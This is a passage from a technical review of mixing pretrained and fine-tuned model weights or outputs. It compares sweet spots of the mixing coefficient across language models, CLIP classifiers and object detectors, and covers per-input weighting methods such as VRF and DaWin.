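| Model | Maths, supervised | Other tasks, supervised | Maths, reinforcement | Other tasks, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.42 | −0.95 | +5.15 | +1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.79 | −4.50 | +6.48 | +0.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | +14.93 | −2.88 | +10.03 | +0.66 |
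| Qwen3-8B | +16.00 | −2.83 | +14.07 | +0.75 |

They then tested α from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2, as well as 1.5 and 2. In runs where training had improved performance on mathematics, they looked for "sweet spots", values of α that beat the fine-tuned model on both measures. The sweet spots were between 0 and 1 after supervised fine-tuning and above 1 after reinforcement learning.

If each accuracy has a single peak, a sweet spot shows which side of α = 1 both peaks are on, because a value below 1 can beat the fine-tuned model only if the peak is also below 1, and likewise for values above 1. So supervised fine-tuning went past both peaks, and reinforcement learning stopped before either. This result shows how far training went relative to the peaks, but not which peak comes first, so the usual order could hold or fail for either method.

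Xu and colleagues counted any improvement as a sweet spot, however small, and chose the values of α on the same tests that they report. Some of the sweet spots could therefore be noise, particularly after reinforcement learning, where scores on the other tasks hardly change. Xu and colleagues also note that the learning rate and the amount of training can move the sweet spots, as we would expect if α is a fraction of the distance the weights moved in training.

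Their measurements of how much the models' predictions changed partly support this reading. The measure was Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two models' next-word probabilities are identical. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, the divergence from the original model was 0.077 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.041 after reinforcement learning. On the other tasks it was 0.026 and 0.003, respectively.

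Reinforcement learning seems to have moved Qwen2.5-7B in a direction that affects other tasks less than supervised fine-tuning does, as well as moving it less far. After supervised fine-tuning, the divergence on other tasks was 34% of the divergence on mathematics, but after reinforcement learning it was only 8%. For small steps, the divergence on every task grows with the square of the distance moved. As Xu and colleagues point out, the distance therefore cancels out of this ratio, which depends only on the direction.

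### A sweep along a rotation

In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates the columns or rows of a weight matrix instead of adding freely chosen changes to it. They varied the strength of the rotation and published numbers for each step. For small angles, the strength is proportional to the square of the angle, so a strength of 0.3 means about 0.55 of the full angle. This fraction of the angle is the figure most comparable to α. General ability is the average score on tests of instruction following, factual knowledge and reasoning.

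| Rotation strength | Approximate α | Maths (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35.3 | 47.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 43.1 | 48.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 45.8 | 48.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 46.6 | 46.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 47.4 | 45.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 46.9 | 44.4 |

General ability peaks at a lower α than mathematics, about 0.55 compared with 0.84. It also rises 1.7 points above the original model, so fine-tuning on mathematics must have corrected some errors on the other tests.

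The mathematics peak is much less certain. Accuracy drops by 2.4 points between strengths of 0.7 and 0.9 and then rises by 1.9, which suggests that noise is as large as most of the differences near the peak. In a separate comparison in the same paper, a uniform scaling of 0.4 scored 48.1% on mathematics, higher than anything in the sweep. The two peaks could therefore be much closer together than they appear in the table.

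Huang and colleagues also interpolated linearly between the original and rotated weights. Between α = 0.1 and α = 0.9, mathematics accuracy stayed between 43.9% and 44.6% and general ability between 43.6% and 44.5%. The original model scores 35.3% and 47.0%, so nearly all of the change would have to happen in the first tenth of the path, which is odd. The flat stretch may come from how they built or tested the mixtures, so it is weak evidence about straight paths.

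A model's general score can also fall for reasons other than lost knowledge. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on mathematics, the general score fell by 12.7 points. Almost two thirds of that drop came from one set of short factual questions, where accuracy fell from 26.4% to 2.1%. The model may have forgotten the facts, or it may have stopped giving short answers that the scoring rule accepts.

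Their experiments with longer reinforcement learning roughly test whether more training moves the best α towards the original model. The target measure is the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. With LoRA, which learns a small addition to the weights, the best mixture was at α = 0.7 after 200 training steps and at 0.3 after 500. The mixture at 0.3 raised the target measure from 73.8% to 75.3% and general ability from 43.3% to 48.1%. With orthogonal fine-tuning, the best rotation strength was 0.7 after both training lengths, so only LoRA showed the expected movement.

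These improvements occur partway along the path, whereas Xu and colleagues found theirs beyond its end. The difference in measures probably explains much of the disagreement. Between steps 200 and 500, full fine-tuning raised average accuracy on a single attempt from 47.6% to 48.9%, but lowered the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts from 78.6% to 73.6%. A training run can therefore stop too early for the best single-attempt accuracy but too late for the best chance of success in 64 attempts.

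### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the things in a picture and names them. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors on small specialised datasets, each with 185 training pictures. They measured coverage, the share of objects outside the new categories that at least one of the detector's top 300 boxes still overlaps closely enough to count. The pretrained detectors had learned to find these objects, so coverage also measures retained ability.

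They swept three detectors on two datasets of 22 categories each, one of tabletop objects and one of car parts and damage. Their coefficient is the pretrained model's share, so their recommended value of 0.25 corresponds to α = 0.75. At this value, coverage improved in all six cases, and in-distribution accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. When they chose α for each case from the other five, allowing an average loss of one point, they always got a value between 0.73 and 0.75. Allowing only a quarter of a point moved the average choice to 0.85, and five points moved it to 0.64. So 0.75 reflects how much accuracy they were willing to give up and isn't a peak of either curve.

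In-distribution accuracy falls steeply at smaller values of α. For the YOLOX detector on the tabletop data, it is 80.7 after fine-tuning, 80.0 at α = 0.75, 66.6 at 0.5 and 24.2 at 0.25. CLIP, by contrast, is already a good zero-shot classifier on ImageNet. The pretrained detector has no outputs for the new categories, so Bui and colleagues keep the fine-tuned classification layer at every α. Near α = 0, that layer receives features it was never trained to use. This pushes the in-distribution peak towards the fine-tuned end, regardless of how accuracy on other objects changes.

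Another result shows why retained ability shouldn't be used as a substitute for shifted data. Bui and colleagues took 752 categories from a larger dataset, none of them used for fine-tuning, and divided them into 61 that the pretrained detectors had learned and 691 that they hadn't. After fine-tuning, coverage fell by 2.8 to 9.3 points on the first group but rose by 2.5 to 4.5 points on the second. The endpoint gaps therefore have opposite signs, and the formula predicts a later peak for the second group. A sweep that scored the two groups separately could test this.

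Averaging a detector also involves a choice that doesn't arise with CLIP's vision transformers. Some networks use batch normalisation, which rescales their internal signals using stored running averages of those signals. Training updates these statistics directly from the data, not by following the gradient of the loss. We can therefore average only the trained weights and keep the statistics from fine-tuning, or average both.

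For YOLOX at α = 0.75, Bui and colleagues found that averaging the statistics accounted for about 35% of the recovered coverage on the car data and about 55% on the tabletop data. It also improved in-distribution accuracy by almost a point. Recomputing the statistics from the new training pictures, a common practice when adapting a network, gave similar in-distribution accuracy but 2.2 to 3.5 points less coverage than averaging them. Using the pretrained statistics unchanged recovered most of the coverage but lowered in-distribution accuracy by 14.5 points. Two sweeps of the same pair of detectors can therefore give different results at the same α if they treat the statistics differently.

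## Giving each input its own weight

Developers usually choose α on in-distribution validation data. When accuracy on shifted data peaks at a smaller α, the chosen value is too large for that data, and developers can't tell from the validation data by how much. The best α on shifted data depends on the endpoint gap and the disagreement there, and the same training data are compatible with many values of both. In the two-feature example, the best α is 0.75 if the cue keeps half its strength on shifted data and 1/3 if it keeps a quarter, although the training data are identical. The best α also varies widely across real shifts. For the same two ViT-B/16 models, accuracy peaks at an α of about 0.7 on ImageNetV2 and 0.2 to 0.3 on ImageNet-R, so no fixed correction would suit both.

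Choosing a somewhat smaller α still sacrifices little in-distribution accuracy, because the in-distribution curve is so flat near its peak. In the weight-averaging sweep by Zhu and colleagues, α = 0.7 and α = 0.8 tie on ImageNet at 82.5%, but the shifted mean is 60.6% at 0.7 and 58.9% at 0.8. Reducing α to 0.6 lowers ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 points and raises the shifted mean by another 1.3. How much in-distribution accuracy to give up is a matter of judgement, and some researchers avoid the choice by fixing α = 0.5 in advance, as *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better* (2025) does for its WiSE-FT baseline.

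### One number for many kinds of input

A different approach is to drop the single coefficient. The loss formula for output averaging shows what this could achieve. Suppose a test set contains several kinds of input, where kind i makes up a share qᵢ of the set, has disagreement Dᵢ and has its own best coefficient wᵢ. Using α for everything raises the loss on kind i by Dᵢ(α − wᵢ)², so the total excess loss is

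Σ qᵢDᵢ(α − wᵢ)²

which is lowest at

α* = Σ qᵢDᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢDᵢ

The best single α is therefore a weighted average of the best coefficients for each kind of input, with the most weight on the kinds the models disagree about most.

For example, suppose the best coefficient is 0.9 for photographs and 0.2 for drawings, and the two models disagree equally on both. Accuracy then peaks at a coefficient of 0.76 on a test set with 80% photographs and at 0.34 on one with 20%. A method that gave every photograph 0.9 and every drawing 0.2 would beat the best single coefficient on each set, without knowing which set a picture came from.

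But the peaks can also differ because the best coefficient for the same kind of input changes. In the two-feature example, if all the quantities are normally distributed, the fine-tuned model is the best predictor for every input in the training distribution. A rule learned on that distribution would always set α = 1, however weak the cue later became. Methods with per-input weights therefore provide a test of the cause. If they reach both peaks at once using only in-distribution labels, much of the conflict comes from using one coefficient for inputs whose best coefficients differ.

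### Variance reduction fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues designed variance reduction fine-tuning (VRF) to remove the conflict in this way. It works as follows:

1. Collect the training pictures that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly and the zero-shot model doesn't. Store the fine-tuned encoder's feature vector for each. This is the zero-shot failure set.
2. For a new picture, compute the distance d from its feature vector to the k-th nearest vector in the set, where k is 0.1% of the set's size. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the nearest makes the distance less sensitive to mislabelled pictures. The vectors have length 1, so d is between 0 and 2.
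3. Give the fine-tuned model the weight ω = 1/(1 + exp((d − a)/b)), give the zero-shot model 1 − ω, and average their probabilities.

The constants a and b come from a search on in-distribution validation data. The weight is 0.5 at d = a and falls as the distance grows. Zhu and colleagues made it fall because the ratio of fine-tuned to zero-shot accuracy falls steadily with distance from the failure set. When they measured distance to the whole training set instead, the ratio first rose and then fell, and the method was clearly less accurate. The zero-shot model also gets most training pictures right, so being close to one doesn't mean the fine-tuned model is better.

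The nearest test pictures, at distances of 0.40 to 0.62, mostly show narrowly defined species, such as particular newts and butterflies, which fine-tuning presumably taught the model to tell apart. The farthest, at 1.59 to 1.63, are tattoos, cartoons and sketches. Accordingly, the fine-tuned model gets more weight on average for ImageNet than for the shifted sets.

With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, which Zhu and colleagues use for ImageNet, these distances give weights from about 0.86 down to 0.45. The minimum is surprisingly high, given that the best single α for the shifted mean was 0.3. The likely reason is again the abrupt change near 0.5 when we average probabilities, so a weight of 0.45 often already favours the zero-shot model's answer.

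The table gives accuracies in percent for ViT-B/16 with end-to-end fine-tuning. Entity-30 has 30 broad categories, such as vehicles and insects, and its shifted test set uses different subcategories than its training set. Zhu and colleagues chose α for both kinds of averaging on in-distribution validation data.

| Method | ImageNet | Shifted mean | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Entity-30 | Entity-30, shifted |
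|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.4 | 90.1 | 98.4 | 68.3 | 68.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 53.7 | 98.6 | 96.1 | 96.9 | 68.2 |
| Output averaging | 82.2 | 60.2 | 98.6 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 71.5 |
| Weight averaging | 82.5 | 60.6 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 71.9 |
| VRF | 82.3 | 61.8 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 72.7 |

VRF matches the highest accuracy that output averaging reaches on both ImageNet (82.2%) and its shifted sets (61.8%). This is good evidence that, for averaged probabilities, using a single coefficient for every input causes most of the conflict between the two accuracies.

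The result is weaker for last-layer fine-tuning, where VRF raises the shifted mean from 57.8% to 58.5%, barely above the zero-shot model. In the last-layer sweep by Wortsman and colleagues, the best α scored 2.7 points above the zero-shot model. Their fine-tuned layer was different, but VRF probably still falls well short of the shifted peak in this case.

The best values of a and b also depend on the test set, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. When Zhu and colleagues tuned them separately on each test set, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 82.3%, but mean accuracy on the shifted datasets rose from 61.8% to 62.9%, and accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 3 points.

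Like other forms of output averaging, VRF doubles the compute and storage required. The neighbour search adds only about 1.8 milliseconds per picture. With last-layer fine-tuning, the two models share an encoder, so VRF adds much less compute and storage.

### Switching instead of averaging

If all that mattered were whether a picture came from the fine-tuning distribution, we could use a detector to decide this, then run the fine-tuned model on pictures that did and the zero-shot model on the rest. Zhu and colleagues tried five such detectors, with thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution pictures. Accuracy was 80.8% to 81.5% on ImageNet, and mean accuracy on the shifted datasets was 57.3% to 58.4%. These results roughly match the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and the zero-shot model on shifted data, so switching kept the strengths of each model but gained nothing from combining them.

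They attribute this partly to the detectors, which were built to recognise pictures of new categories and don't use the failure set. But a hard switch based on distance to the failure set did no better, at 81.3% and 58.4%. The larger problem seems to be that a switch discards one model's output. In every test set, each model is right about some pictures that the other gets wrong, and neither is very confident about many of these.

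### Weights from entropy

Oh, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DaWin*, set the weights without a failure set or any training. They use the entropy of each model's predicted probabilities, which is zero when the model gives one category all the probability and largest when it considers every category equally likely. If H₀ and H₁ are the entropies of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models for a picture, its mixing coefficient is

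α(x) = exp(−H₁)/(exp(−H₀) + exp(−H₁))

DaWin first calibrates both models on in-distribution validation data. The fine-tuned model's coefficient is 0.5 when the two models' entropies are equal and 0.73 when its entropy is lower by 1. DaWin then uses this coefficient to average the models' weights, not their outputs.

The method began with an experiment that used the true labels. For ViT-B/32, WiSE-FT with α chosen in distribution averaged 51.0% accuracy on the shifted test sets. Choosing the best α for each test set raised this average to 55.0%. The experiment instead set α for each picture, using the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct category. This raised the average to 60.6% and ImageNet accuracy from 79.1% to 83.4%. The 60.6% and 83.4% figures overstate what per-input weights can achieve in practice, because the true labels show which model is right about each picture.

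The next table compares DaWin, which doesn't need test labels, with WiSE-FT and a hard switch that uses whichever model has the lower entropy. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy followed by the shifted mean, in percent.

| CLIP model | WiSE-FT | Lower-entropy model | DaWin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 79.1 / 51.0 | 78.6 / 52.9 | 78.7 / 54.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.5 / 64.2 | 82.2 / 64.9 | 83.4 / 66.9 |
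| ViT-L/14 | 87.3 / 73.2 | 86.5 / 74.7 | 86.9 / 76.0 |

DaWin improves the shifted mean by about 3 points and loses 0.1 to 0.4 on ImageNet, so it removes much of the conflict but not quite all. (The fine-tuned models are stronger than those Zhu and colleagues used, so the two methods' results aren't directly comparable.) Compared with the models it chooses between, the entropy switch does far better than the detectors did. For ViT-B/16, its shifted mean is more than 7 points higher than either model's, so when choosing a model, it is evidently more useful to know which one is more confident about a picture than whether the picture is unusual.

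Building a new network for every picture would be very slow, so Oh and colleagues sort the coefficients for a test set into two to five clusters and build one network per cluster. For ViT-B/32, three clusters give almost the same accuracy as a separate coefficient for each picture (a mean of 54.36% against 54.41% on the shifted data). Each picture still needs three passes, one through each original model and then one through the averaged model.

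By default, DaWin also adjusts the coefficients using the entropies of the whole unlabelled test set. This uses information about which pictures came from the same source, which a deployed classifier may not have, but removing the adjustment lowers accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

### When confidence misleads

Entropy is useful only if the more confident model tends to be the better one. Oh and colleagues found a strong relationship between the models' relative entropy and their relative loss on most of the data, but a weak one on ImageNet-A and on pictures that both models get wrong.

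DaWin can do much worse on medical images. In *T3*, Imam, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on pictures of blood cells. On shifted data it averaged 14.2%, compared with 61.2% for the fine-tuned CLIP model and 13.3% for the zero-shot model. In distribution it got 16.9%, while the fine-tuned model got 98.7%. Misleading confidence may not be the only reason, because the equal weight average also failed there, with 24.2% in distribution, so no choice of weights near the middle of the path would have worked.

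Imam and colleagues' own method uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' predictions, and gives the fine-tuned model more weight when the predictions differ more. It also gives extra weight to a model that is extremely confident. On three of the four kinds of medical image, the method's accuracy on shifted data is within half a point of the fine-tuned model's. On the fourth, photographs of the retina, accuracy under shift is 43.6% for the fine-tuned model, 55.1% for the zero-shot model and 56.7% for the method. But the method's in-distribution accuracy on those photographs is 52.5%, compared with 58.8% for the fine-tuned model, so the trade-off remains. Setting a separate weight for each image took more than 3,800 seconds, compared with 41 for a single model. Using one averaged weight for each batch of 32 images reduced this to about 124 seconds.

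Most other methods of this kind merge models fine-tuned on different tasks. *SE-Merging* (2025) sets the coefficients for each input by comparing the merged model's internal features with those of each fine-tuned model. *Training-free Task Classification for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2026) notes that many alternatives need a separate routing network trained on large labelled datasets. The potential gains are much larger when the models come from different tasks. When Oh and colleagues merged models for eight tasks, DaWin averaged 86.3% and a uniform weight average 65.9%. But inputs from different tasks, such as digits and satellite images, are easy to tell apart, so this result is weak evidence about shifts within one task.

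### How far a single model can go

These gains don't prove that a single set of weights must perform poorly on one of the two distributions. In the sweep by Zhu and colleagues, weight averaging with α = 0.6 gets 82.4% on ImageNet and an average of 61.9% across the shifted datasets. VRF does no better with twice the compute, and its accuracy on shifted data is below weight averaging's peak of 63.5%.

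Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found another single model that does at least as well in *MERGETUNE*. They continue training after fine-tuning, penalizing both the distance from the zero-shot weights and the task loss along the straight path to the fine-tuned model. For ViT-B/16, the resulting model scores 82.3% on ImageNet and 62.3% on the shifted mean. Averaging its weights with the zero-shot model's gives 82.2% and 62.9%. Some of the conflict on the original path is therefore due to the path's location, and training can reach better weights elsewhere.

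We can also leave the path without training the networks further, by giving different parts of a network different coefficients. *AlphaWiSE* (Jain, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns one coefficient for each of the 499 parameter tensors (the separate blocks of weights) in a model that matches sounds, images and text. The coefficients are the same for every input, so the finished model takes no more compute to run than either of the two models it combines. One of those was fine-tuned on a sequence of datasets without protection against forgetting, and the other was trained to retain what it had learned earlier, so the pair isn't a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version.

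Their most detailed comparison measured how often the top text result for a sound was correct. The model trained to retain earlier learning scored 29.0%, an equal average scored 22.7%, and the best learned single coefficient scored 23.3%. Using 40 coefficients, one per layer or similar block, gave 30.8%, and using 499 gave 30.4%. The extra coefficients helped mainly by avoiding a barrier in the middle of the straight path, where the loss was about five times that of the model that better retained earlier learning. CLIP's path to its fine-tuned version has no such barrier on ImageNet, so extra coefficients should help less there. They would also still have to be fitted on in-distribution data, and a more flexible fit could favour that distribution even more.

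### Flexibility or information

Unlike a single α, per-input methods allow more than one weight, and they set it using extra information, such as the training pictures that the zero-shot model got wrong or the models' confidence on test pictures. Comparing these methods with the best α for each test set helps to separate the effects of these two differences. For output averaging with ViT-B/16, choosing the best α on each of the five shifted sets gives a mean accuracy of 62.3%, calculated from the sweep by Zhu and colleagues, which is slightly higher than VRF's 61.8%. For ViT-B/32, the best α per test set gives 55.0%, compared with DaWin's 54.4%.

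So one well-chosen weight per test set would have matched either method. The methods mostly contribute a way to estimate suitable weights without labels from the shifted data. Varying the weight within a test set seems to add little so far. Tuning VRF's constants on each test set gives 62.9%, about half a point more than tuning α on each.

Success with per-input weights also doesn't identify the cause of the endpoint gap. VRF works because the fine-tuned model's advantage shrinks with distance from the failure set, which would be expected under any of the explanations. Cues learned from photographs may be missing in sketches, ImageNet's conventions may not apply to them, and random fitting error may be larger where there are few training pictures. Part of the trend also follows from how Zhu and colleagues define the failure set, which contains only pictures on which the fine-tuned model did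 better.

Repeating the distance measurement with the average of many fine-tuned models could separate random fitting error from the other causes. Averaging over random seeds and training samples removes much of this error but leaves the cues and conventions that the models share. If random error is responsible, the averaged model's advantage should shrink much less with distance than a single fine-tuned model's does.
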